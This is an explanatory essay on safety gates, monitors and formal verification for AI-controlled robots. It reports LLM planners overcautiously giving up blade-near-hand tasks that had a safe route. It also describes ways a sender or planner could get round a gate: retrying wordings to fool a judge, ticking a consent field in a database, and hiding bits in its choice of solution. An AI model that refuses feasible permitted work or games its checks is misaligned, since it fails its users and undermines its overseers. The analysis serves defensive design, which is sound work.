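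The action gate's error rates are unknown. With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as planners, more than 99.9% of the actions it approved were safe. But a gate that approved everything would also reach 99.9% if the planner proposed only one harmful action in a thousand. The robot never carried out the refused actions, so Zhu and colleagues could not label them as safe or harmful. Without those labels, one cannot calculate what share of harmful actions the gate missed or what share of safe actions it refused. With a weaker planner, GPT-6 Luna, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the gate, depending on the judge.

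The two tasks that the four best planners failed to complete with LEASH both involved a blade near a hand. In one, the robot had to move a cleaver around a hand lying on the direct path to a basket. In the other, it had to put a knife down close to someone's hand. The planners also failed both tasks without LEASH. A camera had shown them where the hand was, and a safe route existed, but they still gave up the task. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious around people.

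Each check by Jev takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds. The arm can wait that long before starting a movement, but a hand can reach the board in the meantime. After approval, only opening the gripper or pouring triggers another check, so LEASH might not detect a hand that slides under the blade during a long stroke.

### What a judge's score establishes

Suppose an arm makes 200 cuts a day, and a hand is under the blade in one cut out of 1,000. Without a gate, the arm would cut someone every five days on average. A judge that misses 1% of hands would reduce this to once every 500 days. If it also rejects 5% of harmless cuts, it would block about ten of them a day. The chance that a hand is under the blade during an approved cut would be about 1 in 95,000.

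This is strong evidence that the board is clear, but its strength depends on error rates measured in other scenes. The judge may miss more hands in poor light or when people wear gloves the colour of bread crust. Asking the same judge twice about the same image adds little evidence, because whatever caused an error the first time will probably cause it again.

A sender can also keep trying to get a harmful command approved. Suppose it varies the wording or the camera angle, and each variation has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The rules in LEASH forbid the planner from resubmitting an unchanged action, but this works only if the planner obeys. Repeated attempts don't help against a correct proof checker, because a false statement has no valid proof.

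A gate can prove that the arm moves only when the judge's score exceeds 0.5, because it has both the score and the threshold. It can also prove that a cut is harmless if no hand is within reach of the blade. But it can't prove that a score above 0.5 means no hand is within reach. Writing "never cut while a hand is present" in temporal logic doesn't change this, because the gate still has to rely on something else to detect a hand.

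## Harm that depends on purpose

Even a gate with a perfect hand detector and a complete, correct description of everything else in the room could not determine whether some commands are harmful. For example, a surgical robot might make an 80-millimetre cut in the abdomen of an anaesthetised patient in a sterile theatre. The cut is treatment if the patient agreed to the operation, but the same cut is an assault if she refused and the surgeon went ahead anyway.

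A drone might deliver identical parcels, each containing a new kitchen knife, to two people. For one, the knife is a wedding present. The other has been getting threats from a former partner, who sent the knife to show that he knows her address. The flight, weight and contents are the same, so by the same-verdict argument a gate with only this information must allow both deliveries or neither.

### What more sensing would reveal

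An X-ray scanner or a chemical detector can often show whether a boxed cake is really a bomb. Better sensors help much less in determining consent, intent or how something will be used later.

No instrument pointed at the operating table can measure consent, even though consent is a fact about the patient, not the sender of the command, and so belongs to the surroundings. The patient gave or withheld it in a conversation, perhaps days earlier, and could change her mind until the anaesthetic took effect. A gate can read a consent form, but the form may be another patient's, or she may have signed it under pressure or withdrawn her consent since.

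Intent can leave evidence, such as the former partner's earlier messages, but a drone's sensors don't detect it. A gate that searched every customer's correspondence for such evidence would itself cause harm.

The gate has to allow or block a command before anyone uses the result. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises this problem for chatbots. A developer can't know whether the recipient of an answer will post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Similarly, when a laboratory machine receives a command to make a litre of pesticide, the gate can't determine how someone will later use it.

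There is a further difficulty with intent. A hand under a blade makes no effort to look like bread, whereas a person with a harmful purpose can copy an honest request. Suppose each command comes with a message $m$, such as a stated reason, and the gate passes it with probability $g(m)$. Honest senders get through at the average value of $g$ over the messages they send. A dishonest sender who can send any of the same messages picks the one with the highest $g$, which can't be below that average. Therefore

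$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{dishonest}) + P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{honest}) \ge 1.$$

The sum was exactly 1 for the bread and the hand, but here it can be higher. If the gate refuses one honest request in ten for clumsy wording, and a dishonest sender has learned a wording that always passes, the sum is 1.1, which is worse than refusing at random. Many real offenders are careless, so the gate would still catch some, but an AI system that can compare thousands of wordings has less reason to be careless. To bring the sum reliably below 1, the gate has to require something that honest senders have and dishonest ones can't easily copy.

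### Rules that leave purpose out

Another approach is to write rules that mention only states of the world. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried this for software agents that carry out users' orders. In one example, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files with no backup. The user meant no harm but left something they took for granted out of the order.

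Weld and Etzioni considered having the agent prove before each action that the action was harmless, which is close to what a proof-demanding gate would require. They called the idea elegant but computationally intractable, and settled for two narrower constraints. The stricter one, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make a condition $C$ false at any point. Let $W_0$ describe the world before the plan starts and $W_j$ the world after its $j$-th action. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every $j$ and every way $\theta$ of filling in the variables in $C$,

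$$W_0 \models C\theta \ \Rightarrow\ W_j \models C\theta,$$

where $W \models C\theta$ means that $C\theta$ follows from the description $W$. For the disk, $C$ is "file $f$ is on the backup tape, or file $f$ still exists". The milder constraint, *restore*, only requires $C$ to hold again when the plan ends, so the agent may open a drawer if it closes it afterwards. A direct order overrides *restore* but never *dont-disturb*.

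Both constraints take the starting state as their reference. If everyone can already read a private file, the agent need not protect it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every *dont-disturb* constraint, so these constraints can never conflict with one another. This assumes that only the agent changes the world. The assumption fails for a patient on a ventilator, whose condition changes whether or not the machine acts.

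When the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which isn't on tape, it detects the conflict by quickly comparing the action's effects with the constraint. It can then satisfy the constraint by backing up the file first, or give up on the deletion.

A rule for the surgical robot could take the same form: "the patient's skin is intact, or the patient has consented". A planner that needs to make the cut could then satisfy the rule by making "the patient has consented" true. Backing up a file makes its deletion harmless, but if "has consented" is a field in a hospital database that the planner can write to, the planner can satisfy the rule by ticking the box without anyone asking the patient. The gate therefore has to receive information about consent through a channel that the sender of the command can't write to.

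The law in the paper's title comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction and forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. *Dont-disturb* covers the first part. Weld and Etzioni call an agent *vigilant* if it also prevents people from harming themselves, as a computer does in a small way when it prompts a user to confirm deleting everything. They suggested adding a name to each constraint to specify whether it binds the agent itself, a particular person such as Sam, or everyone.

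They then explained why this would probably go wrong. The agent has no representation of what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away things that Sam is still using. It might also neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent. An agent with complete information can avoid causing listed harms by comparing states, without knowing anyone's purpose. Preventing harm does require knowing people's purposes, because whether the agent should stop Sam from deleting his files depends on why he is deleting them.

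### Stand-ins for purpose

Because a gate can't observe purpose directly, designers can have it check something that usually accompanies an acceptable one.

| Stand-in | What the gate verifies | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tasks | The command belongs to a listed task | Nobody can use a listed task to do serious harm |
| Stated and signed reason | The holder of a particular key signed this reason for this command | The reason is true |
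| Licensed user | A valid licence came with the command | The licence holder sent it and means well |
| Permanent limit on the device | The command stays within the limit | The limit is strict enough for every purpose, and nobody has altered the device |

A list of tasks suits the surgical robot better than the drone. The hospital can enter each day's operations, and the gate can refuse any cut that doesn't belong to one of them. This stops a surgeon who departs from the schedule, but not one who schedules an operation the patient has refused. It also blocks an emergency operation until someone adds it to the list. For the drone, "deliver a parcel to this address" is a single task that covers both the gift and the threat.

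A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. If the patient signs her consent to a named procedure, and the gate checks just before the first cut that she hasn't revoked it, the gate has about the best substitute for consent it can get. But the former partner can still sign a false purpose, such as "wedding present". His signature would help the police afterwards, and knowing that may deter him.

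Deterrence works less well on AI systems. Omohundro (2025), in *Regulating AGI*, argues that powerful AI systems will be able to hide where they came from, which leaves nobody to hold liable. He proposes *provenance records*, which state who created a model and who has modified it since, and suggests that drone and robot makers refuse control by AI systems that lack such a record. The gate would then check the model's history. A model with a clean history can still send a parcel that a customer intends as a threat, because it has no way to detect the threat.

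Licences can lower the sum of the two error rates, because an honest chemist can get one more easily than a poisoner can. If licensing turns away 19 of 20 would-be poisoners and one honest chemist in 50, the sum falls to $0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07$. Among licence holders, the inequality still applies in full. The check also covers only the credential, which can be worthless. According to *Provably safe systems*, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. The paper also proposes using proof of humanness to keep armies of bots from manipulating the media, but people who have that proof can spread falsehoods too.

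A person could instead judge each request. Omohundro opposes this for powerful AI systems, because people think too slowly and an AI system could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He wants humans to "define the loop" by setting rules in advance that hardware then enforces. This protects the approver, but a rule written in advance can account for a purpose only if its writers foresaw a checkable sign of it, whereas a dispatcher who happened to know about the threats could stop the knife.

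If permanent limits keep a device from doing serious harm whoever sends the command, the gate doesn't need to know what the sender wants. For example, a patient-controlled pump can have a cartridge too small to hold a seriously harmful dose. No such limit helps with a scalpel, as with the bread knife, because the same cut can treat a patient or injure her.

If the worry is the AI system's purpose rather than its user's, a gate can also reduce the system's choices, though this does not constrain the person who set the task. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which defends the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests requiring a proof that a proposed solution is both correct and the only correct one. The system then controls only one bit, whether to submit that solution or withhold it. If 1,024 solutions would pass, its choice among them could carry ten bits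 of hidden information. A robot arm can usually do a job in countless ways, so the rules would have to single one out, for instance by fixing the path and the speed.

### The dispute over proof-demanding devices

In a scenario that *Provably safe systems* takes from another paper, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise its DNA and releases it from drones. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack at every stage. AI design tools would produce only designs proved safe for humans, and the synthesis machine and the drones would then require proofs of their own. In a talk called *Provably safe AI*, Tegmark said that harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

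Dickson answers that nobody can specify or model harm well enough for this. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a state-of-the-art simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state would be just as hard, since a multi-year project at Google had mapped about a millionth of one brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

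Dickson also points out that existing proofs cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proving DNA safe for humans requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Like Smith, he objected that the match between model and world remains unproved. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

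Omohundro has replied that he never expected a machine to work out which DNA is safe. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would list approved sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI system and the synthesiser would refuse all others. A comment published with Dickson's essay similarly argues that Dickson attacks a broader proposal than the one made, and quotes a passage about synthesisers that provably can't make "certain pathogens". The narrower proposal is far more practical. But Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that designs should be provably safe for humans, so the broader claim was theirs, and Omohundro in effect gives it up in his reply.

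The approved list works well against an order for the smallpox genome. The gate compares the requested letters with the list, finds no match and rejects the order, without needing a model of the human body. In this case Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a device can require a proof, Omohundro is right that a coarse rule is enough, and Dickson's argument about modelling doesn't apply. But Dickson also objects that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench is the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect, and that objection still holds. *Provably safe systems* lists provable tamper detection among its unsolved problems.

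The list also slows new research. DNA has four letters, so there are $4^{200}$, or about $10^{120}$, possible sequences just 200 letters long. Almost everything a researcher might invent is therefore off the list until the board approves it.

The rule fails if the board has approved a toxin gene for vaccine research and a licensed researcher orders it to poison a colleague. The order matches the list, the proof is valid, and the machine makes the DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim to stop an attack at every stage is wrong about this stage, and Omohundro's coarse rule adds no protection. Dickson is right that no proof will rule out the harm, but the reason is that the harm depends on the customer's purpose, not that biology is complex. Even a perfect simulation of all 36 trillion cells in the body would give the same result for the vaccine researcher and the poisoner, because they ordered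 the same gene.

A coarse rule can keep a crop-spraying drone inside one farm's boundary. The drone then can't spray a crowd in the nearest town, whatever the sender wants, as long as its position readings are correct and nobody has tampered with it. Dickson expects no proof that drones will never harm anyone, and this rule doesn't provide one, since a farm worker may be standing in the field. But it does block the terrorists' plan for that drone, which is the kind of benefit Omohundro has in mind. No such boundary exists for a delivery drone, because it has to reach people's doorsteps. Tegmark and Omohundro could demand a proof that it flies safely, but the drone carrying the knife would also have that proof.

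*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a test that falls between checking an approved list and simulating a whole body. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair lets the virus enter a cell. This would require modelling only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The test would be overcautious and would block some useful gene therapies, and the larger defence system sketched around it is, according to the post, too hard for current capabilities. The test also wouldn't cover harmful sequences that don't need to enter a cell by themselves. Dickson mentions that someone could insert such a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

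The post acknowledges that the approach doesn't fit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do in ways that averages can't capture. The poisoner and the former partner are both examples of such problems. The post recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well.

Omohundro still relies on precise safety rules in *Regulating AGI*. He acknowledges that formalising them will take enormous effort, and expects AI to help by translating textbooks and manuals into formal language. Many rules in a biosafety manual would be suitable for this, such as which doors must stay shut. But the manual may also require staff to report a colleague who behaves suspiciously, and even with a formal version of that rule, someone would still have to notice the behaviour.

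In a talk on 30 November 2025, also called *Provably safe AI*, Tegmark focused on software. He reported that AI's success rate for proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the program as well, it succeeded in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language. These figures measure how often AI meets a specification that someone has already written. His group was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. A specification for Signal can require that only the intended recipient be able to read a message, but a threat that only its intended recipient can read also meets that requirement.

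## Turning questions about the surroundings into local checks

People have little control over a sender's purpose, but they can often control the surroundings. If a fence keeps everyone away from the bread-slicing arm, no hand can be under the blade. The gate then only has to prove that the blade stays inside the fence, which it can do with the position checks described earlier. Someone still has to make sure that nobody gets in.

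### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers call this *assume–guarantee reasoning*. They describe each component by a contract $(A, G)$, in which $A$ is what the component relies on and $G$ is what it promises in return. According to the standard definition in *Pacti* (2023), a component fulfils its contract if it provides $G$ in every environment that satisfies $A$. The gate therefore has to prove

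$$A \Rightarrow G,$$

or in this case, "if nobody is within reach of the blade, the blade injures nobody".

Such a statement is still true when $A$ is false, and its proof is still valid, but it no longer protects anyone. For example, if someone climbs the fence and the arm cuts them, the gate has still fulfilled its contract.

The fence has a contract too: if nobody climbs it, nobody is within reach. Write $F$ for "nobody climbs the fence", $N$ for "nobody is within reach" and $H$ for "the blade injures nobody". The two contracts combine to give

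$$(F \Rightarrow N)\ \text{ and }\ (N \Rightarrow H), \quad\text{so}\quad F \Rightarrow H.$$

The fence guarantees $N$, so the system as a whole no longer assumes it and relies only on $F$. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the general rule for combining any number of contracts. It also states that one contract can replace another when it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, a gate proved safe for people approaching at up to 2 metres per second can replace one proved safe for up to 1.6, but not the other way round.

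Combining contracts always leaves at least one assumption, but it can replace an assumption that is hard to ensure, such as "no hand is under the blade", with one that is easier, such as "nobody climbs a two-metre fence".

### Fences, weak robots and door switches

Schepp, Thumm and colleagues point out in *SaRA* that fencing is the usual solution in industry. But a fence prevents people and robots from working together. Nobody can hold the loaf or take away the slices while the arm is moving, and someone has to stop the machine to clear every jam.

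A designer can instead make the device too weak to injure anyone, so that it doesn't matter who is nearby. GAMBICA describes removing a hazard through design, where practicable, as preferable to guards or instructions to the user. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 recognises a class of very weak robots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, these robots pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, so their control systems can meet lower reliability requirements. Most industrial robots are too strong for this class. The designer also has to assume that the tool is safe, because a robot that is harmless with a rubber gripper can still cut someone with a knife.

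Some machines need people to reach in too often for a fixed fence. GAMBICA's example of an alternative is an *interlocking guard*, a door with a switch that makes the machine stop or slow down when someone opens it. The switch gives the gate one trusted fact about the surroundings. The gate can then prove that

$$\text{door open} \Rightarrow v \le 0.25\ \text{metres per second},$$

using a function such as Safely Limited Speed. This figure is also the highest that ISO 10218 allows for its reduced-speed function, IBF Solutions reports.

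If the robot takes half a second to slow down, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres before the limit takes effect. The distance between the door and the robot's reach must therefore be at least 0.8 metres plus the length of the person's outstretched arm.

The rule protects people only under two more assumptions, that 0.25 metres per second is slow enough to be safe for anyone inside and that nobody is inside when the door is closed. The first assumption fails for heavy robots and sharp tools, and the second fails if a worker shuts the door without noticing a colleague behind the machine. Designers therefore usually add a reset button outside the fence, which someone must press after checking that the space is empty.

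This check by a person may be much less reliable than the switch. IBF Solutions gives the default requirement for the reduced-speed function as SIL 2, which permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. For a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year, that is at most one in 500 years. If workers reset the machine 2,000 times a year and overlook a colleague once in 10,000 resets, they restart it with someone inside about once every five years. A tampered switch, such as one with a spare magnet taped to it, would make the assumption fail far more often.

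### Planning for everything a person could do

Another way to secure $A$ is to weaken it until it nearly always holds. A gate can assume only that people can't move faster than a certain speed, rather than that nobody is near, and then allow for everything they could do within that limit. Thumm and colleagues took this approach in SARA shield, a gate for robot arms that share a workbench with people. SARA shield builds on a shield by Thumm and Althoff, who paired an AI agent that makes decisions slowly with checks that run much faster.

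In every control cycle, about 6 milliseconds on their robot, SARA shield goes through these steps:

1. It takes the goal of the AI agent's latest action and plans an *intended trajectory*, which moves the arm towards the goal for one cycle.
2. It adds a *fail-safe trajectory*, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
3. It calculates the space that the arm and each part of a person's body could occupy during both trajectories.
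4. Wherever these spaces overlap, it determines whether the contact could clamp the person and compares the arm's energy with the limit for that kind of contact.
5. If the whole plan passes, the arm carries out the intended part. If not, the arm follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

For the third step, the shield starts from the measured position of each body part and lets it move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. One cycle plus braking takes 0.106 seconds, during which the arm travels 28 millimetres. If the camera system has an error of 10 millimetres and a delay of 20 milliseconds, the hand could by then be as far from its measured position as

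$$0.010 + 1.6 \times (0.020 + 0.106) \approx 0.21\ \text{metres}.$$

If the hand is more than about 0.24 metres from the arm, the two can't touch before the arm stops, and the plan passes without an energy check.

### Clamped or free

Closer to the person, the shield has to allow for contact. It counts a contact as clamped if it could trap a body part between the arm and a fixed object such as a table, or between two of the arm's own links. Any of the following rules this out:

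- The body part can't reach the fixed object, or can't touch both links.
- The gap is wider than the body part.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the surface that could trap someone.
- The arm's design prevents the two links from trapping anyone.

A turning link can move away at one end while the other end closes in, so checking only its nearest point would not be enough. If two hands could be in the same gap, the shield adds their thicknesses and uses the lower of their energy limits.

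The shield then applies the energy limits given earlier. If an arm has a pointed corner and strikes like a 4.3-kilogram object, it could touch a free hand at up to 0.42 metres per second but a clamped hand at only 0.10. The arm may move faster than this as long as it would slow down enough before the hand could reach it. Thumm and colleagues compare the energy with the limit only at the start and end of each short interval, so the check could miss a brief peak in between.

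### Why one check per cycle is enough

The proof that the robot stays safe uses induction, as with the braking plans for keep-out zones. The arm starts at a standstill, and from then on it always has a verified braking manoeuvre, either from the new plan or, if that fails, from an older one.

The shield's check of the older manoeuvre still holds if the person has moved since, because it covered every place the person could reach before the arm stopped. Once the arm has stopped, the shield counts any contact with it as safe. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if someone runs into it while it is standing still. The proof's guarantee excludes such collisions.

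### What SARA shield takes for granted

The proof depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail in practice:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The sensors locate every body part within a known error and delay | A second person stands where the cameras can't see them |
| No body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s | Someone stumbles or snatches at a falling part |
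| The arm follows its planned path within a known error | The gripper holds a much heavier load than expected |
| The model includes every fixed object that could trap someone | Someone leaves a toolbox on the bench |
| Body parts are no thicker than the 95th percentile, unless someone informs the system | A worker wears thick gloves |
| Nobody actively moves into a painful contact | Someone reaches quickly across the arm's path |

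The last assumption fits poorly with the speed limit. The shield allows for a hand speed of up to 1.6 metres per second when it predicts where the hand could be, but counts only the arm's energy when it predicts how hard the contact would be. If the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second and the hand comes towards it at 1.6, their combined speed is 1.9 metres per second. In the collision model of two masses and a spring, the energy absorbed by the tissue grows with the square of this speed, so it is about 40 times higher than if the hand were still. Thumm and colleagues note that most similar methods make the same assumption.

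The shield also limits only the initial impact. To keep the arm from continuing to press on a trapped hand, the team added a force sensor that triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds.

### How well it worked

To measure how much the shield slows a robot down, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench for three minutes each, such as stacking blocks and inserting screws. The robot stood still during the recordings. They then simulated how far it would have moved along its path with different safety methods, compared with no safety method.

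| Method | Share of the path completed, blunt tool | Proved safe under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop before any possible contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Adjust speed to the arm's effective mass, assuming people stand still | 83.4% | No |
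| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

Stopping the robot whenever someone is near relies on one fact about the surroundings, much like a door switch. This method takes little computation, but the robot loses 93% of its work when a person stays at the same bench, compared with about 7% under SARA shield. SARA shield needs far more information about the person, but its calculations took only 0.41 milliseconds per cycle on average.

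SARA shield completed 92.5% of the path with sharp tools, almost the same as with blunt ones. Thumm and colleagues say this is because most possible contacts were free, and free contacts have higher energy limits. But the version that treated every contact as clamped did equally well with both kinds of tool, so there is probably another reason too.

People might behave differently around a moving robot, so the team also ran tests with the real robot. The robot completed 93.7% of its path with SARA shield and 55.9% with the method that stops before any possible contact.

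The team tested clamped contacts by having the robot hit a force-measuring device. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its force limit. The team entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the results don't show how well the system would detect a real one.

Their evidence for free contacts is weaker. The robot hit a pendulum of varying mass, and the team calculated the energy from how high the pendulum swung. The calculated energy never exceeded the limit, but it includes only what the pendulum received. The robot had more energy than that unless the impact was perfectly elastic and the two masses were equal. The researchers suspected that the impacts were not elastic, because the pendulum's energy was well below the limit at higher speeds.

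### Checking the assumptions at run time

A device can check some of its assumptions while it is working. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such checks from the safety proof. Its example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the net inflow $f$, in litres per second, at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. If the tank has a capacity of $m$ litres and contains $x$ litres, the proof requires $f \le (m-x)/\varepsilon$.

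The proof also assumes that the water level changes only by the inflow the controller has chosen. Let $x^+$ be the level after $t$ seconds. If the pipes can drain at most one litre per second, the complete check is

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + ft, \qquad x,\,x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon.$$

If two successive readings satisfy these conditions, the change between them is consistent with the model, and the new state "inherits the safety proof" (*Slow Down, Move Over*, 2023). A theorem prover derives the conditions in advance, so the device only has to insert numbers.

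Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 95, and the controller acts every 10 seconds. Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. It allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second and replaces a command for 0.8 with one proved safe.
- The *model monitor* compares the result with the prediction. An inflow of 0.3 should raise the level to 98 litres. If the gauge shows 99, something else is adding water, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor triggers a fallback such as draining the tank.
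- The *prediction monitor* allows for limited deviations in advance. If up to 0.1 litres per second could leak in, it reduces the highest permitted inflow from 0.5 to 0.4.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) places such a monitor between the controller and the actuator, where, like the gates discussed here, it can veto commands. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the device and tried it on robot hardware. Their proofs still assumed that the physical environment matched the model, and their monitors checked this assumption during operation.

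Real readings never match a prediction exactly, so the model monitor needs some slack. With a slack of half a litre per cycle, it would miss a leak of up to 0.05 litres per second, so the prediction monitor would have to allow for that leak. Mitsch and Platzer note that no safety guarantee is possible if there is no limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model.

Detecting a failed assumption is useful only if there is still time to act. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to imperfect sensors, says that a fallback can recover from a violation if the actions that caused it have had no permanent physical effect. The gate can meet this condition for a bad command by discarding it before it reaches the motor. But suppose the bread-slicing arm has a force sensor and a model of how bread resists a knife. A hand resists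 differently, so the monitor would detect the mismatch, but only after the blade had touched the hand.

A monitor also checks only what the model includes. If someone fills the tank with bleach, the level can rise exactly as predicted.

### Who has to secure the assumptions

ISO 10218:2025 divides these tasks between robot manufacturers and installers. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which is Part 1 of the standard, treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". The manufacturer must provide functions such as speed limits and protective stops, and determine the robot's stopping time and distance. Part 2 covers the *application*, which is the robot plus its tool, workpieces, program and surrounding machinery. The installer needs the manufacturer's stopping times to decide where to put the door.

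In terms of contracts, Part 1 covers guarantees a manufacturer can give without knowing where the robot will work, and Part 2 covers whether the workplace meets the assumptions behind those guarantees. The same arm might carry a box of tissues in one factory and hot metal bolts in another.

For this reason, the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO states that only an application can be "developed, verified and validated as collaborative". Zanella and colleagues warn that the belief that certain robots are safe by design can lead companies to neglect other precautions.

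The standard assumes a workplace that excludes the public and has working adults as operators, and it doesn't apply to medical robots or household products. A kitchen robot could meet every requirement and still encounter a toddler, a case the standard doesn't cover.

IBF Solutions reports that the European Union published the references of both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. Robots from companies that follow these parts are now legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. This makes it clearer who must ensure that an assumption holds, but it doesn't show whether anyone can ensure it.

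### Harms that resist all four methods

For some jobs, securing the assumption would prevent the job itself. The table applies the four methods to three examples from earlier sections.

| Harm | Fence | Weak device | One trusted fact | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blade cuts someone who is holding the loaf | Keeps the helper out | Can't cut bread | Needs a reliable hand detector | The arm stops whenever the helper is near |
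| The robot puts a phone in a bowl of water | The bowl has to be inside | The harm needs no force | A moisture sensor would help only with water | The robot never uses bowls |
| The robot drapes a blanket over a hot heater | The heater is already in the room | The harm needs no force | A signal from the heater would help only with that heater | The robot never puts blankets on anything that could be hot |

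If the helper's hand is 10 centimetres from the blade, it can reach it in 63 milliseconds at 1.6 metres per second. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second takes 70 milliseconds to stop, with a delay of 20 milliseconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Because the hand could arrive before the arm stops, SARA shield would have to account for a hand under the moving blade, and no energy limit makes that contact safe. Having a clamp hold the loaf while the helper stays outside a fence would solve the problem, since the job would no longer need a person near the blade.

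The dangers from the phone and the blanket depend on different facts. A designer could add a sensor for any one of these facts, but Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list them all. Assuming the worst doesn't help either. Hand speed has a useful upper limit, but there is no similar limit on what a bowl might contain, short of assuming that every bowl is full of water.

The induction behind SARA shield also fails for the blanket, because it assumes that a standstill is safe. Stopping the arm would leave the blanket on the heater, where it may catch fire an hour later. The shield checks only the time until the arm stops, perhaps a tenth of a second.

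Factories and laboratories can avoid many of these harms by controlling which objects enter the workspace. If a laboratory keeps all bleach out of the room where its robot handles ammonia, the robot doesn't need to check what is in each bucket. Like a fence that keeps people out, this restriction works as long as the staff maintain it. In a home, residents and visitors can leave almost anything almost anywhere, so someone would have to inspect the room before each task.

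## Checking robot plans written by language models against formal rules

Language models now plan tasks for many robots, writing each plan as a list of named actions such as "goto(kitchen)" or "pour(bleach)". Before the robot moves, a gate can check the whole list against written rules about what must never happen or what must happen first. This can catch some of the harm that individually permitted commands cause in combination, such as mixing two cleaning agents. But someone must first translate each rule from English into a formula, and the gate checks only the names of the actions.

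### From a rule to a verdict

The check has four steps:

1. A translator, usually a language model, turns the written rule into a formula in temporal logic.
2. A program converts the formula into an automaton like Schneider's security automata.
3. The planner supplies its plan as a sequence of symbols, one for each action.
4. The automaton processes the symbols in order and accepts or rejects the plan.

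Take the rule "after pouring bleach into the bucket, don't pour in ammonia until you have rinsed it". Write $b$ for pouring bleach, $a$ for pouring ammonia and $r$ for rinsing. The formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(b \rightarrow (\neg a\ \mathbf{W}\ r)\big).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and $\neg a$ means "no ammonia". $\mathbf{W}$, or "weak until", means that the condition on its left holds until the event on its right happens, or forever if it never does.

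The automaton for this formula has three states and starts in "clear". Pouring bleach moves it to "bleach", and rinsing moves it back. Pouring ammonia in the "bleach" state moves it to "rejected", where it stays. No other action changes the state. Suppose a language model writes this plan:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch(bucket) | Clear |
| 2 | pour(bleach) | Bleach |
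| 3 | mop(floor) | Bleach |
| 4 | pour(ammonia) | Rejected |
| 5 | rinse(bucket) | Rejected |

The plan fails at step 4 because the rinse comes too late. If the planner moves the rinse ahead of the ammonia, the plan passes. The check takes five table look-ups either way, so the gate can do all of it itself, without a proof from the planner.

A plan that pours the ammonia before the bleach also passes because the rule covers only the opposite order, even though both orders produce the same toxic gas.

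Temporal logic suits rules about order but handles counting badly. To express "visit the hallway at most three times", a formula has to spell out every entry and exit, while an automaton needs only eight states. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that reasoning about temporal logic formulas is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the formula's length. This processing happens before the robot starts, and once the automaton is built, each step is quick to check.

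### Why a plan can break an "eventually" rule

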